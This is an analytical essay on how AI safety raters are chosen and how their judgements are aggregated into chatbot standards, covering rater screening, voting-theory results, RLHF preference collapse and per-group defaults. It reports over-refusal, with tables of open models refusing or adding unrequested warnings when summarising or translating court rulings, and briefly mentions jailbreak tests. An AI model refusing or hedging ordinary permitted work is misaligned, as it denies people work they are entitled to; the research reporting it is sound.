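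A pass mark can have that effect without anyone intending it. Suppose half the applicants accept explicit scenes and agree with a company's stricter researchers on 70 per cent of test items, while the other half object to such scenes and agree on 85 per cent. A 75 per cent cut-off rejects everyone who accepts the scenes. The remaining raters will then be nearly unanimous about the novelist's scene, and the company may mistake their agreement for a public consensus.

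Whether the rejection is legitimate depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. A company may drop dissenters if the raters are there to extend its own judgement, and it may reject people who get settled facts wrong if they are there to answer questions of fact. Neither reason for rejecting raters applies when the company wants to learn what a population thinks.

Such a company can still remove people who click without reading or who rate the wrong thing, but it should find out which of these has happened before it acts. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public contest to find innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. They hired 14 professional raters to check the entries, and one in ten items came with an expected answer. One rater scored below 75 per cent when judging whether requests were safe. The researchers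 reviewed that rater's work, found that the rater had chosen "unsure" more often than the others, and kept the rater on.

### From gut feeling to a manual

According to Kate Klonick's history of platform moderation, Facebook's first moderators had a short list of things to delete and a rule of thumb, which was to take down whatever made them feel bad. That was workable while they were a small group with similar backgrounds in one office. As its users multiplied and spread across the world, Facebook came to rely on large teams of moderators who did not share the same instincts. It replaced the rule of thumb with a detailed internal manual. Klonick compares the accompanying training to that of lawyers and judges, who learn to set aside their own reactions and apply a rule to the facts.

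BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset from Peking University, went through a similar change within two months in 2023. A contractor picked 70 full-time raters from about 200 candidates, using a test that required 90 per cent agreement with the researchers. The raters earned an estimated $7 to $9 an hour, about twice the minimum wage in Beijing. At first they decided in one step whether an exchange was harmful and which reply was better. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They and the raters disagreed about whether a factual mistake counts as harm and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control.

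The researchers then split the question of harm into 14 yes-or-no questions about categories such as privacy, self-harm and animal abuse. The raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to around 90 per cent.

Some details of the researchers' standard would surprise users elsewhere. The sexual content category listed rape, harassment, pornographic films and "erotic short stories", so a rater who followed it would mark the novelist's scene unsafe regardless of its literary merit. The violent crime category began with arson and street shootings but also covered encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. The researchers thought their raters judged by universal values, but conceded that the raters' similar cultural backgrounds might have narrowed the result. The dataset is in English, and researchers in other countries use it widely.

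A detailed manual makes raters consistent by moving decisions to the people who write it. Facebook's early moderators at least reacted as members of a community, though a small and unusual one, but a moderator or rater who follows a manual closely reveals very little about what any community would tolerate.

Vaguer instructions leave more to the rater's judgment but still influence it. Before the final evaluation of its models, OpenAI told raters that harmless behaviour included not writing sexual or violent content "if it's not asked for". The novelist did ask, so by that standard the scene is harmless. But for borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping with the task. A rater would want the scene if they imagined being the novelist, but not if they imagined a bank's help desk. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey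 said the instructions were clear.

In that final evaluation, raters generally put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, but OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first while they were producing the training data. The same people would therefore have ranked some pairs of answers differently in the two stages, even if their own views had not changed.

Cohere's definition of sexually explicit content covers "arousal-inducing descriptions" and sexual acts that are not educational. This is close to the prurient interest test in *Miller*, but has no exception for serious literary value. Canadian courts have treated consent as important since *Labaye*, but the characters' consent made no difference to the category for Cohere's raters.

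### When professionals and the public see different harms

The Adversarial Nibbler contest shows how much the choice of raters can matter. The 88 people who submitted entries answered questions about what was harmful in each picture. Five of the professional raters then answered the same questions about it.

| Type of harm | Pictures the contestants marked | Pictures a majority of professionals marked |
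|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The two groups largely agreed about how much of the collection was sexually explicit but hardly agreed about stereotypes. The professionals marked only 150 pictures as stereotypes, even counting those that only one of them marked. A company that relied on the professionals' majority would have concluded that its image generator had almost no problem with stereotypes.

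Quaye and colleagues suspect that people recognise stereotypes from their own experience, and they admit that their 14 professionals were probably less diverse than the contestants. This is plausible, but the contest cannot prove it. The contestants were anonymous, so nobody can compare their backgrounds with their answers. They were also looking for harm and competing for places on a leaderboard, which gave them a reason to see it. One contestant submitted more than a third of the entries. The professionals may have learned in earlier jobs to look for nudity and blood, which are easier to define than stereotypes.

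The agreement on sexual content is less useful to the novelist than it looks, because it shows that different people can recognise explicit material, not whether they think a chatbot should produce it.

### What raters add to their instructions

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn why people judge pictures as they do. For *Just a strange pic*, they gave 1,000 of the contest's requests and pictures to 637 people on Prolific, with a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 and could add comments. A third of the raters wrote none, so the 5,372 comments over-represent those with the most to say.

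Many raters went beyond the task. Raters were instructed to focus on the image, but some also judged the prompt, writing that the image was fine but the prompt was definitely harmful. Others treated a badly drawn face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. Nudity tended to distract raters from other concerns, so they might record an image that was both sexual and demeaning as only sexual.

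The raters also brought their own morals to the task, which neutral wording in the instructions evidently did not prevent. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for moral language and found none in the instructions but some in 24 per cent of the comments. Raters who wrote about protecting others, or about purity, which psychologists connect with disgust, gave higher harm scores. Their comments also tended to be on pictures that people disagreed about.

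Asking raters about other people's reactions instead of their own had the clearest effect. Raters scored each picture twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Between the first question and the second, the average rose from 0.77 to 1.13 among men and from 0.98 to 1.21 among women. It rose by 0.34 among White raters and by 0.14 among Black raters. A company that trained on answers to the second question would get a stricter model, but much of the extra strictness might come from raters overestimating how easily other people are offended, as residents of Charlotte did about explicit films.

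Comments are expensive to collect, and people do not always know why they made a choice. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study from Apple, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) worked out raters' unstated rules from their labels alone. They listed things a conversation might contain, such as a false claim presented as fact or a chatbot that changes the subject, and used a language model to mark which appeared in each conversation. For every rater, they then trained a simple model, readable as a short set of rules, that assumes a conversation is safe unless certain combinations of these things appear.

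The researchers checked the method on language models whose rules they knew. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified the difference. When they applied it to five language models acting as raters, the rulebooks predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of the verdicts. Those tests are weaker evidence about people, who may be less consistent. The method is also designed to find only reasons for calling something unsafe, so it would miss a rater who excused an explicit passage because it was well written.

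The researchers then took 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated, and compared each person's rulebook with one built from experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. They had misread the task, and clearer instructions would help. Other raters thought a chatbot should do more than change the subject when a user said something offensive. Some objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly rule out the raters' view.

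A third kind of disagreement was related to age and education. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues propose better training when raters misread the task, clearer rules when the rules are unclear, and a discussion about how to accommodate differences in values.

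Unclear rules and differences in values often overlap, because whoever clarifies a rule has to choose between its possible readings. If a company tells its raters that changing the subject is always a safe reply, a chatbot that answers a novelist's request with a question about the weather will pass. Raters who object will then appear to be making mistakes, and the company may remove them if it tests raters for agreement with its own judgments.

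## Combining the ratings into one standard

A company that has recruited suitable raters, and kept those who disagree with it, still has to combine their answers. The rule it uses can decide the outcome. Suppose three raters each consider three requests: the novelist's explicit scene, a joke about religion and a gory account of a battle.

| Request | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority vote | Refuse only if all object |
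|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scene | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Joke about religion | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Gory battle | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Suppose three raters judge three requests, and each rater would allow a different one and refuse the other two. Majority vote refuses all three requests, because two raters object to each. A rule that requires unanimity to refuse allows all three, because no request is one that every rater objects to.

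In 2013, Alan Miller, a scholar of law and economics, published a theorem showing that there is no fully satisfactory way to combine individual ratings into one standard. He applied it to American law in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024). Courts have never explained how the views of individuals add up to a community standard, and Miller concludes that the standards the courts have in mind cannot exist.

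### Alan Miller's theorem

The model has *n* people and a set W of every work that anyone could create. Each person *i* has a standard Jᵢ, which is the set of works that person considers obscene. People may hold any standard that doesn't condemn every work. The community's standard must also permit at least one work, because freedom of speech would otherwise mean nothing. An aggregation rule *f* combines everyone's standards into the community's standard, f(J₁, …, Jₙ).

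Alan Miller asks the rule to satisfy four axioms. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

- **Homogeneity:** if everyone has the same standard, the community has it too. If J₁ = … = Jₙ = J, then f(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J.
- **Responsiveness:** if everyone stays as tolerant as before or becomes more so, the community doesn't become stricter. If Jᵢ ⊆ Kᵢ for every person i, then f(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⊆ f(K₁, …, Kₙ).
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which standard. If two people trade standards, the result stays the same, so f(J₁, J₂, …) = f(J₂, J₁, …).
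- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all works alike. If everyone swaps their verdicts on two works, or on two equally large groups of works, the community's verdicts swap too. For any such swap φ, f(φ(J₁), …, φ(Jₙ)) = φ(f(J₁, …, Jₙ)).

The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is the intersection of everyone's standards, f(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J₁ ∩ … ∩ Jₙ. Under this rule, a work is obscene only if every person considers it obscene.

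1. **The community condemns whatever everyone condemns.** Let C be the set of works that everyone condemns. Imagine that people relax until each of them condemns C and nothing else. They now agree completely, so by homogeneity the community condemns exactly C. Now go back to their real standards. Everyone is at least as strict as in the imagined case, so by responsiveness the community still condemns all of C.
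2. **The community allows whatever at least one person allows.** Take a work x that somebody allows. Imagine that people become stricter until no two of them allow the same work, each allows an equally large group of works, and one of them still allows x. They are now in the position of the three raters in the table. Each work has either one defender or none. The works with one defender are in identical positions, so by anonymity and neutrality the community must allow all of them or condemn all of them. By the first step, it already condemns the works with no defender. If it condemned the rest as well, nothing would remain permitted, which the model rules out. It therefore allows them all, including x. People's real standards are at least as tolerant as the imagined ones, so by responsiveness the community really does allow x.

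The second step works because W is infinite. Two people who allow exactly the same films can each keep a different half of them.

Alan Miller accepts that no court could use the unanimity rule, because a defendant who lived in the community could prevent a conviction by not finding the work obscene.

### What each practical rule gives up

Every other rule either breaks an axiom or can end up condemning everything. The table adapts Alan Miller's examples to a chatbot.

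| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | The guarantee that something stays permitted |
| Majority vote, with unanimity as a fallback if the majority would refuse everything | Responsiveness |
| Majority vote, plus a fixed list of outputs that the chatbot must always or never produce | Neutrality |
| Majority vote, plus one official who can allow anything | Anonymity |
| Refuse nothing unless everyone condemns at least 1 per cent of all outputs | Homogeneity |

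The fallback rule can make the chatbot refuse more requests after a rater becomes more tolerant, even though it seems the most natural repair. In the three-rater example, the fallback applies and the chatbot grants all three requests. Suppose the first rater comes to accept the joke about religion as well. Two of the three raters now allow the joke, so the majority no longer refuses everything and the fallback no longer applies. The chatbot still tells the joke, but it now refuses the novelist's explicit scene and the battle, although no rater has become stricter.

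A company that sets fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on bomb recipes whatever the raters think, no longer treats all works equally. It also breaks homogeneity if every rater would allow something it prohibits. Giving extra votes to the people a slur targets breaks anonymity. A company can also stop basing its standard on people's judgements altogether, as Canada's courts did when they began using harm as the test.

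### How well the theorem fits chatbots

The theorem requires a rule that works for any combination of standards, including those of people who agree on nothing. But chatbot raters agree on a great deal. Nearly all of them would let a chatbot describe the weather in Seattle, so a majority vote over all possible requests would always allow some. If raters share a core of harmless requests, majority vote satisfies homogeneity, responsiveness and anonymity, and it applies the same rule to every request outside the core.

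Alan Miller considers a similar objection, that the law already protects many works regardless of what the community thinks. He replies that calling a work obscene means it is much worse than average, and not every work can be worse than average. That reply doesn't apply to "harmful", which involves no comparison. A company could show its raters a thousand bomb recipes and reasonably refuse them all. The theorem matters more within a category where the company has already decided to allow some outputs. If it wants its chatbot to tell some jokes about religion and each rater accepts a different kind, a majority vote may reject them all.

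The case for requiring neutrality is also weak when a product can cause physical harm, because a company has good reason to let chemists decide about explosives but not about love scenes. Responsiveness is much harder to give up, since nobody could explain to the novelist why raters becoming more tolerant had led to a refusal.

The unanimity rule would be dangerous in a chatbot because one rater's mistake is enough to allow any output. If each of 40 raters has a 1 per cent chance of clicking "allow" by accident, a recipe that all of them would condemn has about a one in three chance of getting through. With 1,000 raters, it would almost certainly get through.

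### Outputs that lie along a scale

The 2013 theorem assumes no agreed way of ranking works from mild to extreme. Better rules exist when there is an agreed ranking. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Alan Miller (2026) represents each person's standard as a stretch of a line. One of his examples is how far left or right a chatbot's answer may lean before a person finds it unacceptable.

Suppose three raters place answers on a scale where higher numbers lean further right. The first accepts anything between 1 and 6, the second anything between 2 and 3, and the third anything between 4 and 5. If they vote on each position separately, two of them accept answers between 2 and 3, and two accept answers between 4 and 5, but only the first accepts answers between 3 and 4. A majority vote would therefore allow the first two ranges and forbid the one between them.

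An *endpoint rule* avoids this by combining the lower limits and the upper limits separately. The community's lower limit is the p-th lowest of the individual lower limits, and its upper limit is the q-th highest of the individual upper limits, where p + q is at most n + 1. With three raters, the median rule sets p and q at 2. The second-lowest lower limit is 2 and the second-highest upper limit is 5, so the community accepts everything between 2 and 5.

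Alan Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only ones that satisfy responsiveness, anonymity and two further conditions. The first is that small changes in people's standards have only small effects on the result. The second is that the rule may use the order of positions on the line but not the distances between them. Endpoint rules also give people no reason to exaggerate their standards, provided they prefer results closer to their own range.

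A company could try this with the novelist's scene by ranking drafts from tame to explicit and adopting the median rater's limit. But people also care about other qualities, such as violence, which mattered more to the Tennessee viewers. Unless raters agree on what counts as more extreme, the company can't rank the drafts on a single scale, and the original theorem applies again. Alan Miller leaves standards with several dimensions to future research.

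### What training does to a 70–30 split

Most raters only say which of two outputs is better, not whether they would allow either one. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A, which stops before the sex scene, and 30 per cent prefer answer B, which describes it explicitly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the formula that standard reward models use to connect choices with scores:

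share preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Dividing A's share by B's share leaves e^(score of A − score of B). The gap between the scores is therefore:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

At this point the disagreement survives, because a gap of 0.85 corresponds exactly to a 70–30 split. It largely disappears in the next step. The company trains the chatbot to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result is:

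odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

If the original model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are e^(10 × ln(7/3)) = (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1. It therefore gives A about 99.98 per cent of the time. The novelist would get the explicit scene about once in 4,800 attempts, even though three in ten raters preferred it.

If only 45 per cent of the pool prefers A, the odds are (45/55)¹⁰, or about 0.134 to 1, so the model gives A about 12 per cent of the time (0.134 ÷ 1.134). A different pool of raters can thus make a chatbot usually explicit instead of almost always tame. Chance can also have a large effect in a small pool. If the public is evenly divided but 23 of a company's 40 raters happen to prefer A, the trained model gives A about 95 per cent of the time.

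Some companies increase the majority's share before training starts by recording only the choice that most raters made for each pair. If three raters judge each pair, a 70–30 split in the rater pool becomes roughly 78–22 in the data.

A heavier penalty preserves more of the raters' disagreement but also more of the original model's tendencies. If β is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give A or B, the trained model gives A 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters' split. But if the original model favoured B by nine to one, A's share falls to about 21 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that, before this training, the two small models they tested often favoured one of two answers almost completely, possibly because the answers differed in length. With no penalty, the model does best by always giving the answer with the highest score, even if only 51 per cent of raters prefer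 it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, calls this outcome preference collapse.

These figures describe the result that training aims at. Developers often stop earlier, which softens the effect without removing its cause.

A lopsided result is sometimes acceptable. If 10 per cent of raters approved of a bomb recipe, nobody would want a chatbot to supply it one time in ten. Getting the scene on three attempts out of ten wouldn't help the novelist much either. Matching the split among raters makes sense for questions of taste, such as which drink to suggest, but a company has to decide what to refuse. With standard training, it may make that decision unknowingly when it chooses a penalty weight.

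Coyne notes that majority rule is also easier to defend when people who lose one vote can hope to win another. Raters who want franker fiction may be outvoted on every pair of scenes, and even when the margins are modest, training makes the model follow the majority's preference almost always.

### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

With three or more possible answers, the reward model may not give the highest score to the one that the majority prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*. This long-established voting rule here ranks each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

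Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank the explicit scene first, a scene that fades out second, and a refusal third. The other 45 per cent rank the fade-out first, the refusal second, and the explicit scene third.

| Answer | Preferred to explicit scene | Preferred to fade-out | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit scene | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Fade-out | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
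| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the explicit scene to each alternative, but the fade-out has the highest average, so it gets the highest score. If the company had not shown raters a refusal, the explicit scene would have won by 55 to 45. A company can therefore change which of two answers wins by including a third that nobody ranks first.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55 per cent pretended to like the fade-out least, the fade-out's average would fall to 45 per cent, the refusal's would rise to 50, and the explicit scene would win. Paid raters who never learn what happens to their answers have little reason to try this, but a public panel that knows its votes will set the rules on sexual content has much more reason to.

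A Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Some poorer students may then never learn how they could afford college, even though the change is only a small convenience for the majority.

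Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit using only comparisons, however many it has. A company that wants to know how strongly people feel has to ask them. The researchers also warn that giving weight to strong feelings would give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Tests of methods that keep disagreement

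Xiao and colleagues change the penalty so that training rewards variety just enough for the chatbot's answers to match the split in the reward model's scores. They tested a practical version on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. With β at 1, the gap between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's shrank by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT. In runs with β at 0.1, the researchers divided the scores by 0.1 before measuring the gap. A chatbot that matched those enlarged scores would reproduce the 99.98 per cent result, not the 70–30 split.

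Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different criteria. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They did not give the reward model the criterion used in each comparison. The test used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

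An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of the jailbreaks. One version that learned a range of scores for each answer did worse, at 32 per cent. When the researchers took the more cautious approach of judging each answer by the very bottom of its range, that version's figure fell to 13 per cent, and it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers to harmless requests.

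The same caution could lead an AI to refuse to write the novelist's scene. If a few raters strongly dislike explicit fiction, the bottom of its range will be low however much everyone else enjoys it. In effect this reverses the unanimity rule, because a small group's objection may be enough for a refusal.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues directly compared five ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use five-point scales to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models and compared them with the same models before that training.

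| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority vote did. The amount of data may explain part of that difference. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response, and keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed leaves about 260. The paper's main text does not mention equalising the amount of data between methods.

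Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority vote, it produces one rating per response and hides who disagreed. Majority vote may therefore suffer more from losing the strength of people's ratings than from losing the dissent itself. The outcome measure was a toxicity score from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so a lower score does not show that the trained models represented minorities any better.

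### Choosing whose ratings count

With jury learning, a company collects ratings first and then chooses whose count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on social media comments rated by 17,280 people. Five people had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

The system learns to predict how each of these people would score a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's earlier scores and the groups they belong to. An operator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that match, averages the predicted scores within each one, and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. An auditor could use that to see whether a refusal depends on one or two seats.

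Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were wrong by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that used raters' groups but not their individual records was wrong by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using the individual records. The standard model did worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

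Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data, and their verdicts differed from a standard model's on 14 per cent of comments. Some of that difference may come from better predictions rather than the new jurors, because the comparison changed both at once. The comparison also doesn't show which verdicts were better. No juror had seen the comments, so a company using this method would be relying on predictions of what real people would say.

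Reserving seats gives up anonymity, because a member of a small group may count for more than a member of a large one. If the jury also changes with the subject, as Gordon and colleagues suggest for comments about women or race, the rule gives up neutrality too. Giving up both is reasonable for slurs, because the people targeted know more about the harm.

Another family of methods protects the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues, who proposed one called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, argued that a single reward model cannot represent people with diverse preferences. MaxMin-RLHF scores each answer separately for every group and chooses the answer whose lowest group score is highest. Suppose 70 per cent of raters give the explicit scene 9 out of 10 and the fade-out 6, while the other 30 per cent give the explicit scene 1 and the fade-out 6. The explicit scene has the higher average, 6.6 against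 6, but the method chooses the fade-out because its lowest group score is 6, compared with 1 for the explicit scene.

This calculation ignores group size, so 1 per cent of raters could have the same effect as 30 per cent. It also assumes that a 1 from one group means the same as a 1 from another, although people use rating scales differently. The result depends on how the company divides its raters. If it groups them by religion, the most devout may be worst off, and the chatbot will write the tamer scene. Grouping them by occupation may instead make novelists the worst-off group, in which case the chatbot will write the explicit scene.

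## Setting one default or several

A company can combine everyone's ratings into one standard, or it can group its users by country, language, age or community and give each group its own *default*, which is what the chatbot does when nobody has changed a setting. It can also let users, or the businesses that build on its model, change the default.

In the imaginary countries A and B, 54 million of 100 million adults object to explicit scenes. If the chatbot refuses to write them everywhere, it goes against the wishes of the other 46 million. If each country has its own default, with the scenes allowed in A and refused in B, it goes against the wishes of only 22 million, the 18 million people in A who object and the 4 million in B who don't. If users choose for themselves, they each get the setting they want, although some people will still dislike what others are reading. The company has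 to know each user's country in the second case and each user's choice in the third.

### What a single default costs

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court routinely handle detailed accounts of rape and child abuse. The court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and the models sometimes refuse or add a warning. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens, using text from more than 15,000 public criminal rulings. The researchers kept long paragraphs containing a word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, and had three language models rank the 648 extracts by severity. They turned the 100 most severe into 5,200 prompts, covering two tasks and four languages, and ran each prompt three times on five models that anyone can download.

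| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a warning such as "this passage describes a horrific act" could strike a court employee as an attempt to influence how they see the case. The rates would be lower for the court's ordinary work, because the researchers chose the most severe passages. Qwen3's clean record shows that a single default can serve a court if it is permissive enough, but a teenager using the same model would get the same default.

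The models' defaults also varied by language. Llama refused 13.6 per cent of translations into French but only 1.9 per cent of translations of the same passages into German. Gemma added warnings to 41 per cent of translations into English and to about half that share of translations into the other languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute such differences to uneven safety training across languages. If they are right, users already get different standards in different languages without anyone having chosen them.

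A single standard can also miss harm. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability specialists to write guidelines for pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Members of each group had written 400 descriptions of how they wanted to appear in everyday scenes, and three image generators produced a picture from each description. Standard safety detectors passed all 2,400 pictures, but the specialists found that 32.2 per cent of those for the first group and 37.5 per cent of those for the second broke the guidelines. Some showed blind people wearing blindfolds, or adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.

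Other violations were mistakes, such as a badly drawn Braille device or a picture that left out the person. A company could correct many of these by improving its image generator instead of blocking pictures. One specialist labelled each picture. In an earlier trial, agreement was almost perfect for dwarfism (Cohen's kappa of 0.97) but lower for blindness (0.65).

Xu and colleagues conclude that each community needs its own detector, since a rule that matters to one may be irrelevant to another. But a picture of a blind person in a blindfold demeans blind people no matter who asked for it. The company could therefore apply the guidelines for every user, based on whom a picture shows, and would not have to find out which users are blind.

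The third drawback of a single default is that it can leave out answers that many people would prefer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three answers were written to reflect different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced reply to someone grieving, and the fourth came from Llama 3.3. The researchers used these choices to score how secular or traditional people were, and whether they put more weight on self-expression or on security. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the models' answers on the same scales.

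People's values varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both the secular and self-expression scales as the lowest-scoring models. The requests concerned matters such as travel and writing, so the study measures whose values the models' answers reflect, not how often the models refuse.

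### Ways to vary the standard

The most thorough method is to train a separate version of the model on each group's ratings. The system has to know which group a user belongs to, and the company needs ratings that show how the groups differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual way of collecting these ratings often fails because the answers that models write for raters to compare are too alike. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional one. Similarly, if every draft of the novelist's scene leaves out the sex, raters in any country cannot choose an explicit version.

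The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent, and the answers worked better for training than those from 21 different models. The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from raters in the five countries and published them as the Community Alignment dataset.

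A method that needs fewer resources is a **filter that reads a policy**. An ordinary filter learns one definition of harm in training, while this kind is given the definition as text with each check. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents policies on six subjects, including graphic sexual content and dangerous challenges, for the company's downloadable filter gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can adapt or translate the policies. They need to know which policy suits their service, but if the same policy applies to everyone on the service, they don't need to know anything about individual users.

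Giving a safety filter a written policy does not ensure that it can apply the policy. When Xu and colleagues gave their disability guidelines to five specialised safety detectors, four caught almost nothing. The fifth scored 0.27 and 0.31 for the two communities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means catching every violation without a false alarm. Random guessing scored slightly higher. Turning the guidelines into yes-or-no questions helped, as it had for the human raters of BeaverTails, and the general-purpose model GPT-4o reached 0.78 for dwarfism. The best score for blindness with any prompting method was only about 0.5. These detectors were tested on pictures, so the results may not apply to text filters, but a company should test a filter on each new policy before relying on it.

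Settings let the user or business give the system the context it needs. For a business, the setting is usually a standing instruction added before every request. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested several such instructions on Llama with 500 prompts, half of which had previously produced a refusal or a warning. One sentence identifying the court halved the refusals. A longer instruction that expressly permitted sensitive content reduced warnings but had only a moderate effect on refusals, so a business cannot assume that more explicit permission works better. The researchers also altered the model itself to remove its refusals, which worked but made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. That risk is smaller on a court's private computers than in a public chatbot.

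The model cannot check whether it is working for a court. An AI company can check who its business customers are before it lets them change a setting, but it knows much less about members of the public. For the novelist, the company would need only for the user to opt in to explicit fiction and some assurance that the user is an adult.

A model that **presents several views** in one answer needs no information about the user. It could offer a grieving person both religious and secular comfort, or set out the main positions in a political dispute. This works poorly for the novelist's request, because a chatbot that shows both a tame and an explicit version has already written the explicit one.

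Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of teaching a model to follow instructions made it worse at adopting a particular person's judgements and at reproducing the spread of opinion in a population. Models without that training followed instructions poorly. Sorensen developed a training method that improved both instruction-following and some forms of variety, so companies may not have to choose between them.

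### Age as a test case

American law has long allowed the definition of obscenity to vary with the buyer's age. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shop owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, and the shop could legally sell them to anyone aged 17 or over, but New York law prohibited selling minors material harmful to them. The Court held that the state could define obscenity differently for the young to support parents and protect children's welfare, as long as it was rational to think the material might harm children.

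The New York law relied on what the "adult community as a whole" considered suitable for minors. A company that followed it would recruit adults to judge whether a scene suited a 15-year-old. It would not ask 15-year-olds, even though they are the community whose reading is affected.

The law also protected a seller who had made a reasonable attempt to find out a customer's age. A shopkeeper can usually do this by looking at the customer, which a website cannot do. Texas therefore required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. Visitors could prove their age with official identification or transaction records.

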